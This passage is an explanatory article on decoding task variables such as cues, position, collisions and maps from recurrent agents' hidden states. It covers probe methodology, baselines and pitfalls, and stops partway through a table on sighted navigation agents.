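# Decoding task variables from recurrent agents, and telling conjunctive codes from separate ones

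## Recurrent agents, hidden states and task variables

A recurrent agent is a program that chooses actions using a neural network whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next. This activity, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers that serves as the agent's working memory. Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts in a simulated environment and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make rewarding actions more likely. To learn what the memory contains, an experimenter records hidden states while the agent performs a task, then trains a separate model, called a decoder or probe, to use them to predict some fact about the task, such as the agent's position, a signal it received earlier, or the time since the task began.

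### Partial observability and the need for memory

An environment is partially observable when the agent's observations contain only part of the information about the environment's current state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Battleship game in which each observation shows only whether the last shot hit, not the board of earlier hits and misses. The agent therefore needs memory to avoid squares it has already tried.

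The standard formal description of a task with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At time t the environment is in a state s_t, which changes with the agent's actions and determines the rewards. The agent receives only an observation o_t, which depends on s_t but may leave much of it out, so the best action can depend on the whole history of observations and actions. The belief, which is the probability of each possible state given that history, keeps all the information in it that is useful for choosing actions. In a known environment with few states, Bayes' rule computes the new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation. This calculation is rarely possible in real environments, so a recurrent network has to learn some substitute for it.

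Experimenters can test how much a task depends on memory by removing the agent's memory. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without vision to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents succeeded in about 95% of episodes in unfamiliar houses, but in almost none when their memory covered only the current observation. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, found a similar gap in a simulated drone that had to fly through traffic on patchy sensor data. A network without memory stalled near 10% success with three other aircraft, while a recurrent network progressed to ten aircraft.

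Recurrent networks can also do better for unrelated reasons, so a gap of this kind needs careful interpretation. In several simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with part of the state hidden beat memoryless agents that received all of it. Memory of the missing information cannot explain that result. A fairer test compares agents that differ only in how much of the state they observe.

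### The recurrent update

At every step the network combines its previous hidden state with the new observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The function f is the same at each step and its weights stay fixed after training, so only h_t changes within an episode. Many agents also take the previous action as an input. The update then has the same form as the belief update. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) took this parallel as their reason to look for beliefs inside hidden states.

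In the simplest recurrent network, f is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function g:

$$h_t = g(W o_t + U h_{t-1})$$

where W and U are matrices of learned weights. Such a network overwrites all its activity at every step. It is also hard to train on long delays, since the error signal that should connect a late reward to an early observation tends to shrink as it passes back through the steps between. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, describe the two common remedies. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, learned values between 0 and 1, that set how much of its old activity each unit keeps and how far the old state influences the new content. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the memory cell, with gates that control what the cell drops, what it takes in and how much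 of it appears in h_t.

An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, the hidden state h_t and the cell state. Wijmans and colleagues decoded from both together, while Conrad and colleagues used h_t alone. Decoding from h_t alone may miss a variable that is encoded in the cell state.

### Reading policy and value from the hidden state

The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action. The value is the total reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counted at a discount. In a common design both come from h_t through small output networks, or heads. The simplest heads are linear:

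$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\pi h_t + b_\pi)_a, \qquad V(h_t) = w_V \cdot h_t + b_V$$

The policy head computes one score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The value head computes a single number. Heads can be deeper. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses a GRU with 512 outputs that feeds a policy head and a value head, each with two further layers of 256 units. The networks used by Lambrechts and colleagues have no separate policy head. They estimate a value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

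These designs affect what we can expect a decoder to find. If the heads receive only h_t, then everything that influences the action has to pass through h_t, including facts visible in the current observation. Some agents, such as Conrad and colleagues' drone, use one recurrent network for the policy and another for the value. The two hidden states serve different purposes, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

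### Task variables

A task variable is a quantity the experimenter defines to describe the task, such as the agent's position, the cue it saw earlier, or the time since the start. The network receives no list of these variables, and training does not require any unit or group of units to correspond to one.

Some variables are visible in the current observation. The agent must remember others, because they appeared only in earlier observations, or infer them, because no observation contains them directly. For example, the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues receive their own position as an input but have no collision sensor. They can detect a collision only by comparing the action they took with the movement that followed. If a step forward produces too little motion, the agent probably hit a wall.

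The same quantity can fall into different categories in different tasks. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Endless T-Maze, where the agent observes its position in the corridor at every step but sees the cue only at the first. The Rune T-Maze in *ALER* (2026) hides both the position and the cue. A variable can also change category within an episode. Conrad and colleagues' drone receives the direction of its destination for five steps and then goes forty steps without it.

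Decoding a visible variable is weak evidence of memory, since the network may just be passing along its current input. Experimenters must also check that the observations don't reveal a supposedly hidden variable. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm weigh an object, put it down, wait, and then act according to the weight. The observations during the wait should have contained no information about the weight. Yet a decoder that used only those observations identified the correct weight class out of four 88.5% of the time, against 25% by chance, because the loaded arm had set the object down slightly out of place. After Li and colleagues returned the object to a fixed position, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance.

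Task variables can be abstract. One example is the co-state, the rate at which the best achievable return changes as the environment's state changes. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) tests whether hidden states contain it. Because the co-state is related to the state, it could be predicted fairly well from the hidden states of a network that tracked only the state. The study therefore measures how well a linear model predicts the co-state from the true state, and treats that score as the highest that state tracking alone could produce. Similar overlaps between variables appear in much simpler tasks.

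### The corridor task

In one example task, an agent moves along a corridor with ten positions. At position 1 the observation contains a cue, left or right, which changes at random between episodes. Positions 2 to 9 all look alike. Position 10 is a junction that looks different from the rest, and the agent must turn there. A turn that matches the cue earns +1, and the opposite turn earns −1.

The task closely resembles the T-maze that Bakker introduced in 2001 in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*. Bakker's agent saw a "road sign" at the start, then the same three-digit observation in every corridor cell, and a different one at the junction. With an LSTM, it learned the task in all ten training runs at every tested corridor length up to 50, while a simpler recurrent network could not learn the task in corridors nearly that long. Tao and colleagues still recommend the T-maze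 as a first check on any memory method, partly because the best possible score is known exactly.

The table sets out what a successful agent needs at each point.

| Position | Observation | Correct action | Needed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cue | Forward | Nothing |
| 2 to 9 | Identical corridor cells | Forward | The cue, for later use |
| 10 | The junction | The turn that matches the cue | The cue, for use now |

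Li and colleagues express the difference between "for later" and "for now" in bits, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely alternatives. In the middle of the corridor, the agent walks forward whatever the cue was, so the current action requires zero bits of memory. But the agent must still carry one bit through every cell, because no later observation will reveal the cue again. An agent that forgets the cue can only guess at the junction, and will be right half the time.

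Position is missing from the last column. Because the junction is recognisable, the agent can walk until it gets there without counting its steps. If the junction looked like every other cell, the agent would have to count. A value head also gives the network a reason to track position. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, the expected return at position p, for an agent that still holds the cue, is

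$$V(p) = 0.98^{\,10-p}$$

which rises from about 0.83 at the start to 1 at the junction. Accurate value estimates thus require information that the choice of action does not.

The T-maze agents of Lambrechts and colleagues, which learned to estimate values, did carry such information. With a corridor length of 50, the maze had 102 possible states (51 positions times two reward locations), which take about 6.7 bits to tell apart. The hidden states of the best agents contained about 6.5 bits about the state, although the turn depends on only one bit.

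Agents also store information that serves neither purpose. Lambrechts and colleagues gave agents observations that included randomly drifting quantities with no bearing on reward. Information about these quantities in the hidden state declined during training but did not vanish, and with four of them it remained larger than the information about the maze. Li and colleagues penalised their agents for every bit stored, but some successful agents still stored up to 1.5 bits in a corridor task that required only one. In another of their tasks, the agent saw three bits and later had to report one of them. Successful agents still held 2.7 bits on average after the question appeared, when one was enough. An ordinary GRU or LSTM faces no penalty on storage, so there is little reason to expect it to store less unneeded information.

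An agent can also store memory outside its network. In a wide corridor, it could walk along the left wall after a left cue and the right wall after a right one, then read the cue off its own position. Li and colleagues found a robot policy whose arm hovered in places 5.7 centimetres apart depending on what it had seen. The policy did not use this information from the arm's pose, and its later choices were no better than chance.

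In the corridor task, two pairs of variables overlap. An agent that walks without stopping is at position 5 on step 5, so a decoder for position also decodes elapsed time. Random variation in movement separates the two, as in a version by Lambrechts and colleagues where the agent moves in a random direction on 30% of steps. The remembered cue also coincides with the planned turn. *ALER* adds marked cells, or runes, along the way and requires the agent to remember the state of a rule as well as the cue, so the cue alone may not determine the turn.

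### Two questions about the hidden state

The first question about a trained corridor agent is whether its hidden state encodes a given variable. In a successful agent, it almost certainly encodes the cue, unless the agent has found a way to store the cue outside the hidden state. It may or may not encode position, depending on the heads, the training and how the junction looks.

If the hidden state encodes both variables, it may encode them separately or jointly. In a separate, or factored, code, the hidden state is a sum of one part for position and one part for the cue, so switching the cue from left to right changes the activity in the same way at position 3 as at position 8. In a joint, or conjunctive, code, the effect of the cue depends on where the agent is. In the extreme case, each of the twenty combinations of position and cue has its own activity pattern. Measures of information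 cannot distinguish the two kinds of code, because both can identify all twenty combinations perfectly. Telling them apart requires tests of how the activity is arranged.

Most of the methods for both questions came from neuroscience, where researchers apply them to recorded neurons instead of hidden units. Some studies stay close to neuroscience experiments. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trains recurrent agents on a task that mice also perform, and matches the agents' inputs and actions to those of the mice. The task is to run along a track and stop in a reward zone, with or without cues that mark it. In an artificial network, unlike a brain, an experimenter can record every unit, replay the same episode exactly, and set the hidden state to any chosen value partway through.

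## Training a decoder and checking what its score means

Interpreting a decoder trained on hidden states takes care, because the decoder can score well for reasons unrelated to the agent's memory and can score badly on a variable that the network stores without error.

### The procedure

The experimenter first freezes the agent's weights and runs the agent through a few hundred episodes with its usual policy. At every step, they save the hidden state h_t, the value y_t of the task variable, and the episode number. For the corridor agent, 500 episodes of ten steps give 5,000 pairs of hidden state and label, where the label is the cue or the position.

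The experimenter next splits the data by whole episodes, for example 400 to train the decoder and 100 to test it. They then standardise each unit's activity in both sets by subtracting the unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training episodes alone.

If the task variable is a number, such as position, the usual decoder is ridge regression. It predicts Wh + b, and its weights W and offset b minimise

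$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y_i - W h_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the average squared error over the n training steps. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reason for standardising is that a unit with weak activity needs a large weight to have any effect, so without rescaling, the penalty would fall mostly on such units.

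If the variable is a category, such as the cue, the usual decoder is logistic regression. It turns weighted sums into probabilities, p(k | h) = softmax(Wh + b)_k, and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here the first term is small when the decoder gives the correct category a high probability. In both cases the experimenter chooses λ by trying several values on a few training episodes set aside from the rest, and does not use the test episodes until the end.

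For a number, the common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

computed on the test episodes. A perfect decoder scores 1. A decoder that always answers with the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The average error in the variable's own units, such as 0.4 cells, is often easier to interpret.

When a decoder predicts categories, plain accuracy can overstate its performance if one category is rare. The corridor agent spends one step in ten at the junction, so a decoder that always predicts "not at the junction" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each category, and that decoder's balanced accuracy is 50%.

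*Hidden States as Value Gradients* follows this procedure closely. It fits one ridge regression to all time steps from 80% of the trajectories and reports R² on the other 20%. It also drops the first 5% of each trajectory, because the hidden state starts at zero and has not yet accumulated information. The study repeats the analysis for ten separately trained agents of each type, which matters because two training runs can produce different networks.

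### Why the split follows episodes

Hidden states at neighbouring steps are usually very similar. If the experimenter assigns single steps to the training and test sets at random, almost every test state has a near-copy in the training set. Suppose a network has three units and has completely forgotten the cue, but each episode leaves some other lasting trace in its activity:

| Episode | Hidden state at every step, roughly | Cue |
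|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | Left |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | Right |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | Right |
| D | (0, 0, 0) | Left |

A coin toss decided each cue, so nothing in the hidden state can predict it. Yet the weighted sum −h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 0.5 is positive for B and C and negative for A and D. A decoder trained on some steps from every episode learns this rule and scores 100% on the remaining steps. By changing only the signs of the three weights and the constant, it could have fitted any of the sixteen possible results of the four coin tosses. A decoder trained on A, B and C and tested on D is right half the time, as expected for a coin toss.

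The decoder in this example has learned to recognise episodes. This is easier with larger networks, since a linear decoder on 64 units can fit any two-way labelling of up to 65 states in general position.

The same error occurs in brain recordings. In 2023, *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* examined two sets of scalp recordings with 60 and 185 samples per trial. Random splits of the samples gave significantly higher accuracy than splits that kept blocks of data together.

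Some recordings have no episodes to split by. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* recommends leaving 32-second gaps between training and test data, after finding that scores fell as the gaps grew longer. An agent that runs without resets needs similar gaps. Preprocessing can also leak information. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* notes that cleaning steps fitted to a whole recording let test data influence the training data, though perhaps only slightly. Standardising hidden states with statistics from the training episodes alone avoids the equivalent problem.

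Whole episodes can be near-copies too. In the basic corridor task, an agent that always walks straight ahead produces the same ten hidden states in every episode with a left cue. Any split then tests the decoder on states it was trained on. Random variation in the agent's movement or observations solves this. If episodes fall into groups, the experimenter can hold out whole groups. Su and Zhang (2026) did this in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* with simulated drone videos that came from a limited number of programs.

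### Present, decodable and used

A claim that a hidden state "contains" a variable can mean that the state carries information about the variable, that the variable is linearly decodable from the state, or that the agent uses the variable. Su and Zhang give formal definitions that distinguish these meanings.

Information is present when the mutual information between hidden state and variable is above zero:

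$$I(h; y) = \sum_{h,y} p(h,y)\,\log\frac{p(h,y)}{p(h)\,p(y)} > 0$$

This holds whenever knowing h changes the probabilities of y at all, regardless of the decoder. Whether a variable is decodable depends on the type of decoder. It is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of unit activities predicts it on held-out data better than the proper baselines. Use is a property of the agent. By Su and Zhang's definition, a system uses a variable if setting only that variable to a different value changes the system's output.

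None of these guarantees the next. Suppose y follows a bell curve centred on zero and the hidden state contains only y², which gives the size of y but not its sign. Since both signs are equally likely, the best guess for y is always zero, and no decoder of any kind reaches an R² above zero, even though the hidden state contains information about y.

Suppose two units a and b each take the values +1 and −1 at random, and y is their product. A decoder that multiplies the units recovers y perfectly, but no weighted sum of them predicts y better than guessing its mean. A hidden state can also hold y in one unit and an unrelated quantity z in another, while the agent's action depends only on z. A decoder can then read y without error even though y has no effect on the action.

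It is also very easy for a representation to contain information about a variable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough decoder with enough data can learn any task from it. A decoder's score is therefore informative about the hidden state only when compared with what the same decoder could achieve by other means.

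### Information in the current input

The simplest such route is the current observation. To check for it, the experimenter trains a second decoder on o_t alone, using the same labels and the same split, as Li and colleagues did with their robot arm. In the corridor, the cue can be decoded from both o_t and h_t at position 1. The observation decoder's score falls to 50% from position 2 onwards, so a high score from h_t at position 5 means that the network has retained the cue.

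A variable may also be computable from the last two or three observations, as speed is from two successive positions. Training a decoder on a short window of observations shows how accurately the variable can be decoded with only that much memory.

*Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (Reddy, 2026) isolated the effect of the input more directly. Its 64-unit networks had to store eight four-bit patterns in sequence, wait four steps, and reproduce them. From each state recorded during the storage phase, Reddy ran the network forward one step with each of the sixteen possible next patterns and recorded how the hidden state changed. Since all sixteen runs started from the same state, any difference between the changes came from the input.

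A ridge decoder used the change to recover all four bits in 100% of cases for a simple recurrent network, 99.5% for a GRU and 80.4% for an LSTM. The pattern had arrived at that same step, so, as Reddy notes, these scores do not show that it survives the delay or that the network uses it later.

### Information that any recurrent network carries

A recurrent network mixes its past inputs into its hidden state even if its weights are random. In a network without the squashing function, the hidden state is a sum of all past observations, each multiplied repeatedly by U:

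$$h_t = W o_t + U W o_{t-1} + U^2 W o_{t-2} + \dots$$

In the corridor, the cue arrives at step 1 and all later observations are the same in every episode. At step t the hidden states after a left and a right cue therefore differ by

$$U^{\,t-1} W (o_{\text{left}} - o_{\text{right}})$$

With random weights, this difference is almost never exactly zero. If each step halves it, about 0.4% is left at position 9. A decoder with a weak penalty can still use that 0.4% to identify the cue every time if nothing else varies between episodes, so an untrained network can match a trained one's decoding score on the basic corridor task. The comparison becomes informative when episodes also contain noise or distracting inputs, which can obscure such a small difference.

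For comparison, the experimenter takes an untrained network with the same architecture, feeds it the observations the trained agent received, and trains a new decoder on its hidden states. The untrained network gets the same observations because, if it chose its own actions, it would visit different places and produce different data. Navigation studies use the same comparison.

A decoder can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang decoded parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTM layers. A linear decoder labeled 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer, and 96.3% when an untrained recurrent network replaced the trained LSTM layers. The untrained network still received ELMo's trained representations of single words, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the recurrent layers could add little.

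Comparisons with untrained networks are useful for other measurements as well. Reddy measured how much of the hidden state's movement at each step is accounted for by the average movement from that state, before the next input is known. In trained networks this share was about 95% for the GRU, 94% for the LSTM and 55% for the simple network. The gated networks acquired their high shares through training rather than from the gates alone, since before training the same two networks had shares of about 27% each and the simple network had 66%.

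### Decoders that do the work themselves

A flexible decoder can compute or memorise the answer instead of finding it in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a decoder has to identify each word and memorise its label. The decoder's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

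The table shows their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Decoder | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The decoder with 1,000 hidden units gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over twenty points on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and stronger weight penalties could all raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on this task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain decoders, did not reliably raise selectivity.

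Linear decoders did not always score highest. In finding which word in a sentence each word depends on, a decoder with a hidden layer reached 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear one. But the decoder with the hidden layer scored slightly higher on random labels than on the real ones, so its advantage on the real task is hard to interpret.

The untrained network almost matched ELMo's second layer on accuracy, but its selectivity was 20.6, compared with ELMo's 31.4. Hewitt and Liang concluded that decoders on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

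Later work disputed parts of the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the decoders used a random model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the decoder, and a low score may just mean that the input's identity is hard to read from the representation.

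For an agent, recurring situations take the place of words. The corridor has twenty combinations of position and cue, and an experimenter could give each a random label. If the twenty hidden states are linearly independent, a linear decoder can fit any labels. It will score 100% on the control task, so its selectivity will be zero or below even if the hidden state encodes the cue clearly. Control tasks are informative only when there are many more situations than the decoder can memorise.

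Despite the criticism, control tasks have stayed in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend reporting them, along with using the simplest adequate decoder and repeating the analysis across training runs and data splits. They also suggest a measure that Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, the description length. One version trains the decoder on the first part of the data, uses it to predict the next part, adds that part to the training data, and so on. It then adds up the surprise at each correct label:

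$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i, \text{earlier data})$$

If a variable is easy to decode, the decoder needs few examples and the total is small. A decoder that can only memorise gains little from earlier data, so each new situation adds to the total. The measure therefore reflects the effort of decoding as well as the final accuracy.

Experimenters can also vary the size of the decoder. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, trained decoders to predict the next ten moves of a language model finding its way through a grid. This agent is not recurrent, but the same problem arises because a powerful decoder could plan the route itself. Each decoder had to predict all ten moves at once, so that it could not build a route from its own earlier answers. After the model had reasoned about its move,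 a two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% for a one-layer decoder. A four-layer decoder did no better than the two-layer one.

Arghal and colleagues argue that if the decoders were planning, the largest would have done best. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because with only 3,000 training trajectories, a larger decoder may have overfitted.

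### Variables that follow from other variables

In the corridor, elapsed time predicts position. If random movement weakens their correlation to 0.9, a linear decoder that receives only the time predicts position with an R² of 0.9² = 0.81. A hidden state that encoded only elapsed time would give the same score, so 0.81 is the baseline for position.

The experimenter can also train a decoder on time and hidden state together. If this raises R² from 0.81 with time alone to 0.90, the hidden state explains 0.09 of the 0.19 that time leaves unexplained, or about 47%. The same calculation works with the current observation in place of time.

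This comparison greatly changes how to interpret the results in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*. The agents had to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only part of its state. The baseline, a linear prediction of the co-state from the true state, had an R² of 0.870. Decoders on the hidden states of GRU agents also averaged 0.870, which is no more than state tracking alone could give.

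The LSTM agents reached just 0.727. Of the six types of network in the study, only S6, whose update is linear in the hidden state, clearly beat its baseline when trained on reward alone. It reached 0.909, which was 0.049 above the baseline. The study recalculated the baseline for each agent on the states that agent visited. This was sensible because how closely two variables are related can vary across an environment.

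The study then added a training objective that pushed hidden states towards an estimate of the co-state. GRU agents now reached 0.950, 0.088 above their baseline. State decoding also improved, from 0.929 to 0.985, so better state tracking may account for part of the gain.

The hidden state could also produce this margin over the linear baseline without representing the co-state as such. When an agent acts optimally, the co-state is a nonlinear function of the state, so a hidden state that contained squares or products of the state variables could beat the baseline. One could test this by training the same network only to estimate the state and decoding the co-state from it. If that network also beat the baseline, the margin would be little evidence that the original network represents the co-state.

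### When a low score misleads

Barez and colleagues call it a misuse of decoders to conclude from low accuracy that a network does not encode a property. Sometimes accuracy is low because there is too little data. Su and Zhang tried to decode how fast a drone was approaching or receding from a vision network's representation of about 150 video sequences. The best correlation on held-out data was 0.08, but they calculated that their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. The representation could therefore have explained a third of the variance in speed and still gone undetected.

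A variable can also account for very little of the variance in activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input. In one experiment, also described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network computed an easy linear feature and a hard nonlinear one, both without error on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

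The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. In the 2024 experiments, adding more linear features also reduced the share of variance that the other features explained. Adding an easy variable to a task may therefore reduce the variance explained by a harder one, even if the network still computes the harder one correctly.

Low variance is not the same as low decodability. The network's own final layer is linear and reads the hard feature perfectly, so a linear decoder with enough data can too. Problems arise when the experimenter first compresses the activity to its few largest directions of variation, or uses a strong penalty. If a single direction with variance s² determines the variable exactly, ridge regression shrinks its predictions by the factor

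$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 0.05, a direction with variance 0.50 keeps 91% of its proper weight and gives an R² of 0.99. A direction with variance 0.05 keeps only 50% and gives an R² of 0.75, even though it carries the variable as exactly as the first. Standardising single units doesn't prevent this, because a low-variance direction can contribute a little to the activity of many units.

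In Reddy's LSTM, other activity limited a decoder's score for the incoming pattern to 80.4%. The score rose to 100% after Reddy subtracted the average change across inputs from each starting state. The remainder was only about 6% of the change, measured by squared size, but it was enough to identify the pattern every time. The subtraction requires running the network from the same state with every possible input, so it is practical only when there are few inputs.

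The form of the decoder can cause a low score as well. Arghal and colleagues asked a decoder what occupied a given cell of the grid, such as a wall, the goal or the agent. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, a decoder with a hidden layer was right for 75.7% of cells and a linear one for 39.1%. They took this as a sign that the model stores its map nonlinearly. But both decoders received the model's activity and the cell's coordinates x and y side by side, so the linear decoder's score for "goal" had the form

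$$w \cdot h + u_1 x + u_2 y + b$$

The activity h adds the same amount to this decoder's output for every cell, so the decoder ranks the cells in the same order as candidates for the goal, whatever the model stores. It therefore can't follow a goal that moves from grid to grid. A separate linear decoder for each cell would be a fairer test of whether the model stores the goal linearly.

In principle, a system can store and use information that no simple decoder can read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. The system stores each intermediate result and uses it at the next step, but the result looks like noise without the key.

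Standard decoders can also fail on trained recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read and then repeat up to nine symbols from an alphabet of thirty. The smallest networks represented each symbol by the same direction in the hidden state wherever it occurred in the sequence, and encoded its position by magnitude, which was larger for earlier symbols. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because one has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

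A version with a single unit shows the principle. Let each of three symbols be +1 or −1, and store them as

$$h = s_1 + 0.4\,s_2 + 0.16\,s_3$$

The sign of h always equals s₁, because the other two terms together never exceed 0.56 in magnitude. Subtracting s₁ leaves a remainder whose sign equals s₂, and subtracting the s₂ term as well leaves one whose sign equals s₃. h therefore determines all three symbols exactly, but a linear decoder on h reaches an R² of only 0.84 for the first symbol, 0.13 for the second and 0.02 for the third.

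Csordás and colleagues built a decoder that peels off symbols in this way and compared it with standard ones. The table shows the share of sequences each decoder recovered.

| Hidden units | Linear decoder | Decoder with a hidden layer | Peeling decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

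The 1% score makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is, because a sequence counts as correct only if every symbol is right. A decoder with 60% accuracy on single symbols would get all nine right in about 1% of cases. Still, the gap between 1% and 97% is large, and a more flexible standard decoder barely helped.

One likely reason for this form of storage is that 64 units are too few to give each of the 270 combinations of thirty symbols and nine places its own independent direction. Feedback from the network's output also mattered. While repeating the sequence, the network received each symbol it had just produced as its next input, so it could subtract that symbol and uncover the next. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks without this feedback, a linear decoder recovered 89% of sequences.

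It is unclear how common such codes are. The evidence comes from small GRUs on one simple task, and an onion representation suits only a memory that the network reads out in order. The representation was also hard to find. The researchers first looked for linear storage and didn't find it, then thought of peeling after noticing that the gates of the small networks closed gradually and all together.

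The peeling decoder's success did not prove that a network stored symbols by size. The same decoder recovered 96% of sequences from the 64-unit networks trained without feedback, which a linear decoder could also read. An intervention distinguished the two kinds of network. Csordás and colleagues replaced a stored symbol by adding a change of the size that the onion scheme predicts for its position in the sequence. This produced the intended sequence 87% of the time in the networks trained with feedback and 41% of the time in the others.

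## What decoders have found about position and remembered events

Position is a natural variable to decode because a moving agent has an obvious use for it. The results need careful interpretation, because many agents receive their position as an input and some are trained directly to report it. Decoding a past event, such as a collision or a cue that has disappeared, is usually better evidence of memory.

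### Collisions in blind navigation agents

In 2023, Wijmans and colleagues published one of the most detailed studies, on blind agents in unfamiliar houses. At every step, their network receives the goal's location, the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point, its previous action, and a signal that shows when the goal is close. Decoding the agent's current position would therefore reveal nothing about memory. The informative variables are those missing from the input, such as past collisions, past positions and the layout of the house.

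The network has three LSTM layers of 512 units each. The decoders take the hidden state and cell state of all three as input, a total of 3,072 numbers. A logistic decoder used these to identify whether the last action had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues then retrained the decoder with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes most weights towards zero, and kept only the ten units with the largest weights. The decoder was 96% accurate using only those ten units. In a two-dimensional plot, their activity formed one cluster for collisions, one for unobstructed steps forward and two for turns.

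The 98% accuracy is less impressive than the study's comparison with 50% for random guessing suggests. Collisions may be rare, in which case balanced accuracy would be a better measure. The collision also happened only one step earlier, and even an untrained network mixes together the inputs that reveal it. The ten-unit result is more informative because it shows that a very small part of the memory carries a strong collision signal. The other 3,062 units may also carry the signal, since the penalty removes units that only repeat what others contain.

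Some of the agents' memory lasts much longer. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from only the last k observations and let the agent continue from there. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The networks had not trained with shortened memories, so the 1,000-step figure is only approximate. But agents trained with a limit of 256 steps also performed worse than agents with unlimited memory, so observations from several hundred steps back seem to help.

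### Maps of unfamiliar houses

To find out whether the memory contains the layout of the house, Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw a map from the agent's final memory. The map is a grid in which each cell is either free or blocked, and only cells within 2.5 metres of the agent's path count. The score is the overlap between the decoded map and the true one:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{cells free on both maps}}{\text{cells free on at least one map}}$$

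In houses that were new to both the agent and the decoder, the average overlap was 32.5%. A decoder trained on the memory of an untrained network that was fed the same path reached 12.5%. Training the agent therefore made the layout much easier to recover.

The decoder, a large nonlinear network, supplied some of the map from what it had learned about how houses usually look. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. A blind agent cannot have sensed that second wall, and Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory alone is not enough to produce such a map.

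Part of the score may also come from the path. Every cell the agent has walked through is free, so a memory of past positions gives a partial map. Comparing the score with that of a decoder trained only on the list of past positions would show how much more the agent's memory adds.

The results for sighted agents, which had a depth camera, were mixed:

| Memory of the sighted agent | Overlap | Balanced accuracy |
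|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained | 42.9% | 53.1% |

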